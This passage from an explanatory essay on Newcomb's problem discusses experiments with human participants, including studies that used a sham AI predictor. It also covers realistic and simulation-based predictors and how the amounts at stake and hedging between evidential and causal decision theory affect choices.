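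Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment was about voting, where a single ballot hardly ever changes the result. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election. In one theory, the margin depended on how many of a party's own supporters turned out, so a student's decision to vote could be a sign that like-minded people would vote too. In the other, the margin depended on people who supported neither party, and the student's decision was no sign of what they would do. More students said they would vote after reading the theory about supporters, although their own vote had the same causal effect under both theories.

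Voting does not require the self-deception that the cold-water experiment did, because you can openly decide to vote and still regard yourself as typical of your party. In this respect it is closer to Newcomb's Problem. But the students only said what they would do, and an election may simply be more exciting to take part in when your own side might win by turning out.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite other studies with similar results, in which people adjusted their answers to personality questionnaires, their ways of solving problems or their pledges to charity so as to get a favourable sign about themselves. Their own model gives the wish for good news a mathematical form. A person has some important characteristic θ that they can't observe directly, such as the type of their heart. The total value of an act x is then

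V(x) = u(x, θ) + λ Σ v(θ) P(θ | x)

The first term is the ordinary value of what the act causes. In the sum, v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to discover that the characteristic was θ, and P(θ | x) is how likely θ seems given the act. The weight λ sets how much this *diagnostic utility* counts, so a person with λ = 0 cares only about what the act causes.

Applied to the boxes, the model needs very little of this motive to produce one-boxing. Suppose that the prospect of a full box feels as good as M is worth, and that of an empty box feels like nothing. One-boxing then gains λ(2R − 1)M in good news and loses K in money, so it comes out ahead if

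λ > K / ((2R − 1)M)

With the usual sums and R = 0.9, the weight on good news, λ, has to be more than 0.00125, which is also the threshold for a doubt about causal influence. So someone who is certain that the choice affects nothing could still take one box, giving up $1,000 for the pleasure of walking away with a box that is probably full. A follower of EDT, by contrast, takes one box for the money.

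### When you can see the million

If people take one box because they don't know what the boxes contain, they should take both when they can see inside. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the large box if it expected you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million, and otherwise left it empty. You see the million and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

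If people could see a million in the large box, most would apparently still take both boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* describes this as the most common view, although the theory it defends recommends leaving the $1,000, because only people who would leave it are likely to see the million in the first place. This is an impression of opinion among people who discuss such problems, not the result of a poll. The case for leaving the $1,000 is even weaker if the large box is visibly empty, since the $1,000 is then all the money available. Many people who take one box when it is closed would therefore take both whatever they saw inside. This has the same form as the pattern Shafir and Tversky found in the prisoner's dilemma.

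But a follower of EDT would choose the same way without any lapse in reasoning, because once the million is in view, the choice is no longer evidence about it. Followers of EDT can also deny that they violate Savage's principle, because they apply it, like dominance, only to events that are probabilistically independent of the act, and the contents of the closed box are not independent of it.

Someone who tacitly treats the choice as a cause should also switch when the boxes become transparent. A person can half-believe that leaving the $1,000 helps to put a million in a closed box, but it is much harder to believe this about a million already in view. All three explanations therefore predict that most people will change their answer, so the fact that they do can't be used to choose between them.

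A better test would keep the box closed. Before choosing, people would say what they would do if they knew it was full, and then if they knew it was empty. Asking questions like these removed the disjunction effect in Tversky and Shafir's experiments. Anyone who had been drawn to one box only because they hadn't considered the two cases should now take both boxes. A follower of EDT would answer "both" to each question and still take one box, because the contents would still be unknown and the choice would be just as strong evidence about them as before.

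Greene and colleagues came close to running this test without intending to. The payoff questions in their second experiment made people consider each state separately, which uncertainty is supposed to discourage. The disjunction effect therefore explains the two-box majority in that experiment at least as well as weaker beliefs about causal influence do. It explains less well why some participants still refused the money, though nobody had asked them what they would prefer in each state.

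The explanation works least well for decision theorists who take one box. They know they would take the $1,000 whether they saw a million dollars in the other box or saw that it was empty, yet they leave the $1,000 when that box is closed.

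## Beliefs about the predictor

A follower of EDT can't choose without an opinion about how good the predictor is. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, described a being that had never, as far as you knew, been wrong about your choices. It had also often been right about other people in the same situation, many of them similar to you. He didn't say how it made its predictions, so readers have to imagine a method, which could be anything from shrewd judgement of character to a machine that copies their brain. People who imagine different methods can reasonably choose differently, because the method affects what their choice is evidence for and, in at least one case, what it causes.

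### How good the predictor has to be

Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. He expected everyone to take both boxes if its accuracy were only 60 per cent. But even at that accuracy, with the usual sums, the expected value under EDT is $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. If he was right about what people would do, those who take one box when the predictor is nearly perfect are not simply applying EDT to the accuracy they are given.

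Neal points out why very high accuracy might matter even to someone who follows EDT. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, you can suspect that you are among the tenth of people it can't predict, and so that you can infer little about yourself from its record. It is much harder to believe that you are the one such person in ten thousand. Someone told that the predictor is right 60 per cent of the time may think its accuracy in their own case is close to 50 per cent.

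Raising the predictor's stated accuracy can make the predictions harder to explain or believe. Leslie (1991) imagines having faced the boxes 20,000 times, often choosing at the last moment and as randomly as possible, while a Professor Laplace predicted every choice correctly. Leslie writes that the grounds for opening both boxes could still seem as strong as ever. But nobody could foresee a nearly random choice from knowledge of your character, so a reader who tries to explain this record is left with trickery, backward causation or something stranger. Other readers don't believe in such a predictor. The forum post *Operationalizing Newcomb’s Problem* says its author first wanted to take both boxes for this reason. People's beliefs about the predictor can therefore differ a good deal from what they are told, so an experimenter who wants to know what participants believe has to ask them.

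### An AI with no record

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, did ask participants about their beliefs about the predictor. They ran four online studies with a total of 1,305 participants. In three of the studies, people played for real money, with a sure $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. They were told that an AI system had predicted their choice and set the contents, which could no longer change. Participants had to pass a comprehension check but were not told how reliable the AI was. The AI actually made no predictions. In the first study, for example, the experimenters had programmed it to "predict" one box for everyone.

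Other participants faced the same payoffs with a random device in place of the AI. In the first study, the random device was a spinning wheel, and the AI appeared as a robot whose eyes followed the mouse cursor. The second study compared an AI with a random generator and also varied whether people had contact with the system first. Some people in the AI group had a short conversation with a chatbot, which began by asking about the last expensive thing they had bought. It was instructed to end by summing up their personality and telling them that it knew what they would do next. Some people in the random generator group watched ten trial draws instead.

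The third study used three stories without real payoffs. In one, you have interviewed at Company XYZ, which makes offers only to candidates it expects not to interview elsewhere. Its decision is final, but you haven't heard the result when you choose whether to accept an interview with another company. Declining corresponds to one-boxing. The predictor was either an AI that had analysed past hiring data or a manager with years of experience, and a control version left out the prediction. The other two stories were about a free mobile-data coupon and a choice of tasks on a freelancing site.

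| Study | What settled the outcome | One-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | Random wheel | 26% |
| | AI, shown as a robot | 41% |
| Second (601 people) | Random generator, no trial draws | 15.3% |
| | Random generator, after ten trial draws | 15.3% |
| | AI, no conversation | 45% |
| | AI, after a conversation | 42% |
| Third (303 people, stories only) | No prediction | 10.6% |
| | AI | 26.7% |
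| | Human expert | 36.6% |

In the first two studies combined, the odds of one-boxing were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with the random device (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70), which is a large effect for a predictor with no track record.

With the random device, between 15 and 26 per cent of people took one box and left the dollar behind. No theory recommends this, because the choice neither affects the contents nor gives any evidence about them. These people may have misunderstood, or enjoyed the gamble. If as many people would have done the same with an AI, the AI accounts for about 15 percentage points of one-boxing in the first study and 28 in the second, and only that share needs an explanation that involves prediction.

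Human experts had a somewhat stronger effect than the AI in the stories (odds ratio 1.67, p = 0.032), so the effect isn't limited to AI. Some of the difference may come from dislike of AI. One participant would "prefer human decisions, not AI", and another wouldn't want to work for a company that hired this way, which is a reason to take the other interview whatever the prediction was. Some participants also seem to have one-boxed in the stories because they thought their choice could affect the outcome. One who declined the interview didn't want to "jeopardize" the offer from XYZ, although the company had already decided.

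Naito and Shirado also report that one-boxing reduced people's earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent. They calculate both figures by holding the prediction fixed. If the AI always predicts two boxes, the 42.9 per cent of people who took one box get nothing instead of $1. If it always predicts one box, they get $3 instead of $4. A causal decision theorist would calculate the loss this way, and the method suits these studies because the AI wasn't predicting anything. If the AI had been accurate, the one-boxers would have earned more than the two-boxers.

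### Were they reasoning from evidence?

The sums in these studies allow a check that the usual ones don't. With $1 against $3, EDT's threshold for one-boxing is far above the usual 0.5005:

R > (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 2/3

In the second study, after choosing but before seeing the result, participants estimated how often in 100 plays the AI would predict the choice they had made. The average was 62.1 without the conversation and 62.9 with it, compared with about 50 for the random generator. People did credit the AI with some skill, but too little. With R = 0.62,

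V(one box) = 0.62 × $3 = $1.86

V(both boxes) = 0.38 × $4 + 0.62 × $1 = $2.14

EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes to anyone with the average belief, and so does CDT.

An average can hide different individual beliefs. Suppose 40 per cent of participants thought the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and everyone else thought it was guessing. The average would still be 62 per cent, and EDT would recommend one box only to that 40 per cent. If participants had followed EDT, one-boxers would have given much higher estimates than two-boxers, but Naito and Shirado found no significant difference between them (p = 0.080 without the conversation and 0.634 with it). Some one-boxers may well have believed the AI was accurate enough and followed EDT. If so, other people with similar beliefs took both boxes, and some one-boxers must have had estimates below the threshold.

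The estimates also leave out half of what EDT needs. Each person said how often the AI would match the choice they had actually made, and nobody said how often it would have matched the other one. If R₁ is the AI's accuracy for one-boxers and R₂ its accuracy for two-boxers, EDT recommends one box when

3 × (R₁ + R₂ − 1) > 1

or when the average of the two is above 2/3. One participant "actually believed that the AI would predict that we would choose only one box". Someone who thinks so will estimate a high accuracy after one-boxing, but has no evidential reason to one-box, because on that view the $3 is there whatever they choose.

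EDT could favour one box for some of the one-boxers, depending on how they value money. If $3 is worth more than about 4.2 times as much to them as $1, 62 per cent accuracy is enough. That isn't absurd for such small sums, and people who liked taking risks were more likely to one-box. But a liking for risk is also a simpler explanation of their choice, since one-boxing here is a gamble that can leave you with nothing.

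Naito and Shirado have a different explanation, which they call "predictive binding". People form an idea of what they will do, assume that the AI has predicted it, and then act in keeping with it. The choice and the prediction then seem like one thing, so only two outcomes look possible, $3 for one box or $1 for both. This would explain why people could take one box without thinking the AI especially accurate. Predictive binding resembles the narrowing of attention in Schmidtz and Wright's second table, where the column for a correct prediction seems to be the only one that matters.

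However, the support for this account is weak. The studies measured how accurate people thought the AI was, but not how strongly they expected to act as they had anticipated. Naito and Shirado estimated the strength of that expectation from the choices it was supposed to explain. Their best model mixed causal and evidential reasoning, and gave an 82.6 per cent probability that the evidential part was larger with the AI than with the random generator. They accept that this result is not decisive.

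The model doesn't fit very well either. On a scale where lower is better, it scored 713, against 716 for purely evidential reasoning and 729 for purely causal reasoning. By a rough calculation, a model with no theory of reasoning would score about 670 if it assumed that 15 per cent of people one-box when the predictor is a random generator and 43 or 44 per cent when it is an AI. Something about the AI, besides the accuracy people attributed to it, was affecting their choices.

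The participants' own explanations suggest several possible reasons for taking only the closed box. One participant assumed that the AI was highly accurate and concluded that the only way to get the most money was to "commit fully" to the closed box, which is close to EDT's reasoning. Others were trying to outwit the AI. They expected it to see them as cautious people who would take both boxes, so they took only the closed one. If they were right about the prediction, that box was empty and they gave up the dollar for nothing. "Evidential reasoning" therefore doesn't describe all of these explanations. Naito and Shirado quote only a few people, so we can't tell how common each kind of reasoning was.

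The result also bears on Nozick's guess that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60 per cent of the time. These participants thought the predictor was right about 62 per cent of the time, and the sums of money gave them much less reason to take one box than Nozick's did, yet more than 40 per cent of them took one box. Even allowing for those who would have left the dollar if a random generator had made the prediction, Nozick's guess is hard to believe when a million dollars is at stake.

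### Five rounds with the same AI

In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the prediction and the result after each round. The AI always predicted one box for about half of them and two boxes for the others, but the participants didn't know this.

One-boxing stayed steady among people who the AI always predicted would take one box, although they could have had $4 instead of $3 every time by taking both. Among those it always predicted would take both, one-boxing fell from 51.5 per cent in the first round to 30.6 per cent in the last. The AI's apparent accuracy with this group therefore rose from 48.5 to 69.3 per cent, although its prediction never changed. So a long record of success with the same players, like the one in Nozick's story, can arise because the players have adapted to the predictor.

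Naito and Shirado stress that 30.6 per cent is twice the rate with the random generator (15.3 per cent), and say that the effect persisted after five failed predictions in a row. The second claim is a little too strong, because people making their fifth choice had seen only four results, and the last round's one-boxers may include some who had taken both boxes earlier and so had seen the AI predict correctly.

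Anyone who one-boxed in every round kept finding an empty box, and should have begun to suspect that the AI expected two-boxing whatever they did. If so, their choice was no evidence about the contents, and EDT would have recommended taking both boxes. But repetition also gave them a causal reason to one-box, because they had no way of knowing that the AI couldn't learn, and a few rounds of one-boxing might have taught it to expect one-boxing. The study can't distinguish people who still trusted the AI's predictions despite the empty boxes from people who were trying to train it.

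### Could anyone build a predictor?

The AI in these experiments was fake, as was Shafir and Tversky's program. Some philosophers doubt that a real Newcomb problem could ever occur. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation satisfies everything we would naturally take the problem to require. Ahmed called the problem a science-fictional situation that no real person has ever faced or ever will face. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez examined the everyday cases that people had proposed as Newcomb problems and rejected them all. He challenged anyone who thinks the problem important to describe a Newcomb problem fully, and to explain convincingly how a rational person could come to hold the beliefs it requires.

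If these doubts are right, we may learn from a person's choice only how they fill the gaps in an impossible story. Neal responds to Bermúdez's challenge by arguing that the problem looks impossible because it demands near-perfect accuracy, and that the conflict between EDT and CDT doesn't depend on this demand. With the usual payoffs, the two theories conflict at any accuracy above 0.5005.

People's choices are predictable to some extent. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, recorded how people moved a computer mouse while they read about the problem and while they chose. The researchers could predict the choice from these movements with 73 per cent accuracy before people made it. They also took the movements as a sign that people were wavering between the two options. Newcomb's predictor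 has to fill the boxes before deliberation starts, so it could not rely on watching people make up their minds. The 73 per cent figure doesn't show whether one-boxers and two-boxers were equally predictable.

Neal's predictor works more like an insurance company. It sorts people into categories by facts such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Nearly every habit differs somewhat from group to group, so one-boxing probably does too. The predictor then needs to know how often people in each category take one box.

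Asking people what they would choose wouldn't be reliable, so Neal's predictor deceives a sample of people into believing that they face the real problem, perhaps by bribing others to vouch for its record, and watches what they do. If the results show that it can't achieve the accuracy it advertised, it advertises a lower figure and tries again on new people. Eventually the advertised accuracy is true, and later participants can believe it on good evidence.

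Neal gives an example with two categories.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Members who take one box | 5% | 55% |
| Chance that the predictor forecasts one box | 13.9% | 100% |

In the population, 15 per cent of people are one-boxers (4 per cent from the first group and 11 from the second) and 85 per cent are two-boxers (76 and 9). The obvious method is to forecast whatever most of a person's group does, which is taking both boxes for the first group and one box for the second. This method predicts correctly for 11 of every 15 one-boxers (73 per cent) and 76 of every 85 two-boxers (89 per cent).

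To make the two rates equal, the predictor also forecasts "one" for a random 13.9 per cent of the first group. It then identifies a few more one-boxers but makes some mistakes about two-boxers, and both rates come to 77 per cent, the highest equal accuracy possible with these groups. Its overall accuracy falls from 87 per cent to 77. Forecasting "both" for everyone would be 85 per cent accurate, but a person's choice would then be no evidence about what is in the box. At 77 per cent accuracy, with the usual prizes, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

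A participant must also be unable to work out the prediction in advance. If you know your group and the predictor's rule for it, as the philosophy student in the Cassandra story more or less did, you learn nothing more about the prediction from your choice. Neal therefore suggests using categories that people can't place themselves in, such as variants of a gene.

Not knowing how other people choose works nearly as well. He considers a predictor that is 70 per cent accurate and a person who knows their own group and its size but has no idea how its members choose. If there are two groups of equal size, he calculates that the person should be exactly 70 per cent confident that the prediction matches their choice. If the groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of the population, members of the larger group should be 71.7 per cent confident and members of the smaller 63.1 per cent.

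Such ignorance is common even among experts. Robert Stalnaker recalls that when he first heard of the problem, he thought it obvious that nearly everyone would take both boxes, and that the predictor could be right 90 per cent of the time just by predicting that choice for everyone.

Your private knowledge of yourself is a bigger threat. You might hit on an unusual argument while deliberating, and doubt that a predictor who knows only your height and schooling could have allowed for it. Neal concedes that he can't rule this out for real people, and that whether his scheme would work is an empirical question. For his purposes, we only need to be able to imagine it working without science fiction. That seems a fair answer to Mackie. It largely meets Bermúdez's challenge too, though the answer relies on participants knowing rather little about themselves and other people.

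### One prediction for everybody

Neal thinks it's clear that you should take both boxes from a predictor of this kind, and he tries to lead one-boxers to that conclusion in steps. He starts with the ordinary smoking lesion, where he takes it as agreed that you should smoke. He then changes the story so that the tickle defence doesn't apply, and says he would still smoke. In this version, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. The lesion works by changing which decision rule people follow, so you have no telltale craving to notice.

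Ahmed had dismissed such a lesion as absurd, because the real correlation would have to include people who had never heard that smoking was a bad sign, and a difference in decision rules wouldn't affect them. Neal replies that we can just as easily suppose that everyone has heard this.

In the next Newcomb problem, the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, say the adults of Toronto. It has found out whether most of them would take one box. If they would, it puts $1,000,000 in everybody's closed box. If not, it leaves all the closed boxes empty. You learn only that the share of one-boxers is either 80 per cent or 20 per cent.

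Suppose you think the two equally likely and see yourself as a typical Torontonian. If you take one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority, and so that your box is full, becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, taking both boxes makes it 80 per cent likely that your box is empty. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing is worth $201,000, the same as with an ordinary predictor who was right 80 per cent of the time.

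But nobody in Toronto can taunt the two-boxers for being poor, because either everyone's box is full or no one's is. The two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because each person takes their own choice as a sign of what most people do.

This case is attractive for two-boxers, but it doesn't refute the argument from average winnings. If there were many cities, half with 80 per cent one-boxers and half with 20 per cent, four in five one-boxers would live in a city with full boxes. One-boxers would then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal grants that cooperators in prisoner's dilemmas between members of the same group can likewise do better on average if groups differ in how cooperative they are, but he answers that you have no control over which group you belong to. The dispute is again about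 whether to compare people in the same circumstances or people with the same information. A single city makes the first comparison much easier to see, which may be why two-boxing seems more natural there.

### Does detail favour two boxes?

On Neal's account, people take one box partly because they have no clear picture of how the prediction works. In the smoking lesion story there are only two possibilities, and you can easily see that smoking is better in each. With a realistic predictor there would be many more. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which church they attend, whether they have read *Peer Gynt* or *The Divine Comedy*, and perhaps how well they bowl. Any of these differences might affect how people choose, or be what the predictor relies on.

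He argues that if you knew exactly which facts linked your choice to the prediction, you would see that you should take both boxes. Since that holds for every possible set of links, you should take both even if you don't know which set is real. He suspects that people overlook this because the causes are so uncertain, and resort to quasi-magical thinking.

The best reply for EDT is Ahmed's response to an earlier version of the argument, by John Pollock. In Pollock's story, the predictor relies on a single gene, and you could take a test to learn which variant you have. Whatever the result, you would then take both boxes, so Pollock concludes that you should take both without the test. Ahmed answers that the test changes the problem, because afterwards your choice no longer gives you evidence about what is in the box. Insisting that you must choose the same way before and after the test assumes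 that only causes matter, which the argument was supposed to prove.

Ahmed's reply succeeds against the step from known causes to unknown ones. That step repeats the dominance argument with more detailed states of the world. The reply has no bearing on Neal's prediction that people will be less drawn to taking one box once they can picture how the predictor works.

Neal offers no experiment to support that prediction, but the stories in Naito and Shirado's third study come close to testing it, since an AI that looks for patterns among past job candidates is more or less his predictor. As he would expect, most people chose the equivalent of two boxes, 73 per cent with the AI and 63 per cent with the human expert. But he also has to explain why many people still chose the equivalent of one box in such ordinary settings, two and a half to three and a half times as many as when there was no prediction.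 The stories didn't state any sums or accuracy, and nobody compared them with a vaguer version, so they can't show that the detail made the difference.

### A predictor that runs a copy of you

A predictor who only sorts people into categories will never be right 9,999 times in 10,000, because people change their minds when a memory surfaces or a pencil breaks mid-calculation. Neal argues that to foresee such choices, a predictor would have to scan your brain and simulate your thoughts in detail, along with the room you will be sitting in. Nobody can do this now, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy even in principle. But he thinks CDT would recommend taking one box if the simulation were good enough.

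His argument assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, whatever it is made of. On that view, a detailed simulation of you is conscious, and its thoughts seem to it just as yours seem to you. So when you face the boxes, you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation. If you are real, your choice has its usual effects, and taking only one box means giving up $1,000. If you are the simulation, the predictor will fill the real box according to what you decide, so your "choice" of one box *causes* the real participant to find $1,000,000.

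Suppose you think each equally likely, and that you would want the real participant to do well even if you turned out to be the simulation. Then by CDT's reckoning

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Much less than an even chance would do. If s is your credence that you are the simulation, CDT recommends one box whenever sM > (1 − s)K, which means

s > K / (M + K)

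With the usual payoffs, this is just under one in a thousand, almost the same as the doubt about causal influence that Ninan's argument requires.

Each assumption is open to dispute. A simulation that cared only about itself would have no reason to enrich someone else, since it would presumably stop existing in a moment. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, because the simulation shares nearly all your thoughts and, for all it knows, may be you. Someone who denies that simulations are conscious can be sure of being real, and Neal says they should treat the predictor like one that uses categories. You might also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the simulated choice comes before the predictor fills the box. Neal is willing to accept that, but would then say that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect accuracy is impossible.

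Either way, Neal thinks the appeal of one-boxing with an almost infallible predictor is no longer evidence for EDT. If such a predictor must use simulation, CDT also recommends taking one box.

The argument doesn't depend on treating you and the simulation as one person who can make only one choice. Neal shows this with a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If you and the simulations each take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, and both boxes otherwise, the real participant expects to win eight cents more than by always taking one. This trivial gain would be impossible if all four had to make the same choice.

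The predictor's method also matters to functional decision theory (FDT). FDT's case for taking one box is clearest when the predictor runs an accurate model of your decision algorithm, and a predictor who only looks up your height and schooling has no such model. Neal thinks FDT might then recommend taking both boxes, in which case its followers would end up with the smaller winnings they criticize CDT for. Or it might recommend taking one box on the ground that earlier participants used the same algorithm as you, an assumption he finds rather extravagant.

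Simulation is much less promising as an explanation of why people actually take one box. Probably few of them have worked out that they might be a copy inside the predictor's computer. None of the participants Naito and Shirado quote mentions the idea, and people who think an AI is right 62% of the time are unlikely to be imagining a duplicate of their own mind.

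## How the amounts at stake change the judgement

Nearly every version of Newcomb's problem sets $1,000 against $1,000,000. In a 1991 lecture, now in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), Nozick pointed out that the $1,000 had received little attention. Howard Sobel had considered raising it almost to a million, and Nozick also considered lowering it.

Suppose the sure sum is one cent. The dominance argument is exactly as good as before, because taking both boxes still leaves you a cent better off whether or not the million is there. Yet Nozick thought that few people would take both boxes and give no weight at all to the argument for taking one. Now suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the sure sum is $979,000. EDT still recommends leaving it behind:

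V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × $979,000 + 0.01 × $1,979,000 = $989,000

Giving up $979,000 for an expected gain of $1,000 seems much harder to defend than giving up $1,000 for a likely million. But CDT recommends taking both boxes whenever the sure sum is above zero, and EDT recommends taking one box whenever it is below $980,000. If people become gradually less inclined to take one box as the sure sum grows, neither theory describes their judgement.

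In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright conclude that nobody has absolute confidence in either kind of reasoning. Someone who did would ignore the amounts, except for the single cutoff at which EDT's recommendation changes, and they think such a person would be irrational.

### A million lives and a stick of gum

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues use more extreme stakes in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021). In their gum case, the transparent box holds a stick of gum. The closed box holds a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

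| Gum case | Cure in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | 1,000,000 lives | Nothing |
| You take both boxes | 1,000,000 lives + gum | Gum |

In the reversed case, the transparent box holds a million doses. The closed box holds either another million doses and a stick of gum, or nothing.

| Reversed case | Cure in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
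| You take the closed box only | 1,000,000 lives + gum | Nothing |
| You take both boxes | 2,000,000 lives + gum | 1,000,000 lives |

MacAskill and colleagues think you should take one box in the gum case and both boxes in the reversed case. In the gum case, taking both boxes loses you a very good chance of saving a million people if EDT is right, while taking one loses you only some gum if CDT is right. In the reversed case, the serious mistake would be to take one box when CDT is right.

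The gum case makes its point well, but the reversed case depends on an almost perfect predictor. Let L be the value of a million lives and g the value of the gum. EDT recommends one box in the reversed case only if

R > 1 − g / (2(L + g))

Even if a stick of gum were worth a millionth of a life, EDT would recommend one box only if the predictor were wrong less than once in two trillion predictions. If the predictor is right 99.99 per cent of the time, EDT recommends both boxes, just as CDT does. One reader raised this objection to MacAskill's forum post *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, which had described the reversed case. The reader thought people would find it hard even to imagine being certain enough of the prediction to take one box. So someone who feels that you should take both boxes in this case may simply be following EDT and allowing for a tiny chance of error.

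Less extreme sums avoid this problem. With $500,000 in the transparent box and a 99 per cent accurate predictor, EDT favours taking one box by $480,000 and CDT favours taking both by $500,000. The predictor's accuracy would have to fall below 75 per cent for EDT to favour taking both. Someone who takes one box when the transparent box holds $1,000 but hesitates when it holds $500,000 can't easily explain the hesitation as a small doubt about the predictor.

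### When one theory is indifferent

MacAskill and colleagues also describe two cases in which one of the theories has no preference. In both, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. In *Almost Equal Amounts*, the sure sum is exactly at EDT's cutoff.

| Almost Equal Amounts | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,980,000 | $980,000 |

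EDT values taking one box and taking both equally, at $990,000, while CDT favours taking both by $980,000. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident in EDT and 10 per cent confident in CDT. It seems clear that you should take both boxes, since you lose nothing according to EDT and gain a great deal according to CDT.

In *Empty Box*, the other box is known to hold nothing.

| Empty Box | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
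|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In this case, both choices have the same expected value under CDT, while under EDT taking one box is worth $980,000 more. Even someone who is 90 per cent confident in CDT seems to have a reason to take one box and no reason to take both.

Neither theory alone recommends both of these choices. But you could make both without weighing the amounts at stake, by following the theory you prefer and using the other to break ties. MacAskill and colleagues accept that cases like these support only the weaker claim that uncertainty about decision theory should sometimes affect what you do. Only cases like the gum case, where the theories disagree and far more is at stake according to one than the other, can support the claim that the size of the stakes should matter.

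### Nozick's weights and MacAskill's hedging

Nozick set out his own solution in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), a book that grew out of the lectures. He gave each kind of expected utility a weight and recommended the act with the highest total, which he called its decision-value:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A)

The causally expected utility, CEU(A), is U(A) in CDT's formula, and the evidentially expected utility, EEU(A), is V(A) in EDT's. When an act makes a large difference to one of these and a small difference to the other, the judgement tends to follow the large difference.

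Nozick also added a term for an act's *symbolic utility*, the value it gets from what it stands for. Asimov's vote for free will is an example. Nozick thought that symbolic utility doesn't follow the usual rules of expected value. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value, and may have none.

Nozick's weights do not measure how likely each theory is to be correct. He thought that causal and evidential reasoning are both legitimate and that each deserves some influence. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explores a different idea, that decision theory should take account of our uncertainty about decision theory itself. If e is your credence in EDT and CDT gets the rest, you should choose the act with the highest *meta expected value*:

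MEV(A) = e × V(A) + (1 − e) × U(A)

This is hedging. You weigh what each theory says is at stake by how likely you think the theory is to be right.

If Nozick's two weights add up to one and he leaves out symbolic utility, the formulas recommend the same choices, but they still differ over the value of learning more. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a book that arrives by time machine from the year 10,000 and proves, to every reader's satisfaction, which decision theory is correct. It costs $5, and lives depend on your choice. Under EDT, you would save the $5 and take one box. Under CDT, you would save it and take both. Yet refusing to pay seems reckless. Hedging explains why, since you might learn from the book that you were about to make a terrible mistake. On Nozick's view, someone who already had the right weights would have no such mistake to discover.

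### How much credence is enough

The credence in EDT that a hedger needs for one-boxing follows from the two theories' formulas:

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = (2R − 1)M − K

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = −K

Weighing the first by e and the second by 1 − e gives

MEV(one box) − MEV(both boxes) = e((2R − 1)M − K) − (1 − e)K = e(2R − 1)M − K

So a hedger takes one box whenever

e > K / ((2R − 1)M)

With the usual sums and R = 0.99, this is $1,000 divided by $980,000, or about 0.001, so someone who is 99.8 per cent sure that CDT is right should still take one box. In the next table, M stays at a million dollars and R at 0.99.

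| Sure sum (K) | How much better one box is under EDT | How much better both boxes are under CDT | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $979,999.99 | 1 cent | 1 in 98 million |
| $1,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | $880,000 | $100,000 | 10.2% |
| $500,000 | $480,000 | $500,000 | 51.0% |
| $979,000 | $1,000 | $979,000 | 99.9% |

Each hedger still switches at a single sum, which depends on their credence in EDT. Someone who gives EDT a 10 per cent chance switches at $98,000, far below EDT's cutoff. A person with no settled credence may gradually find taking one box less appealing as the sum rises.

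Hedging can lead to a combination of choices that both theories reject. This happens when someone with that 10 per cent credence plays two games at once, one with a sure $1,000 and one with a sure $500,000. EDT recommends one box in each game and CDT recommends both boxes in each, but the hedger takes one box in the first game and both in the second. This need not count against hedging, because uncertainty about ordinary facts has the same effect. If you insure half the value of your house, you know that full insurance would be better if it burns down and no insurance would be better if it doesn't.

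### The same threshold as causal doubt

If you are unsure which theory is right, the condition for hedging is the same as the one for someone who follows CDT but suspects that their choice influences the money, with e in place of c. In both calculations, taking one box is worth (2R − 1)M under one possibility and nothing under the other, and you give up K either way.

The two doubts also add up. If a hedger has credence e in EDT and, in applying CDT, gives credence c to an influence strong enough to produce the predictor's record, the condition becomes

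e + (1 − e)c > K / ((2R − 1)M)

A person with credence of only 0.0006 in each would take one box in the standard case, although neither doubt alone would be enough.

So when people become less willing to one-box as K rises, that isn't evidence that they are hedging. Schmidtz and Wright notice the same sensitivity to the stakes and explain it by people's doubt that their choice has no effect on the closed box. They imagine the box on a stage at the far end of an auditorium, with someone thumping around underneath and a predictor who also works as a magician. In that situation, it might be worth betting a few dollars on Nozick's word that your choice can't affect the box, but not a million.

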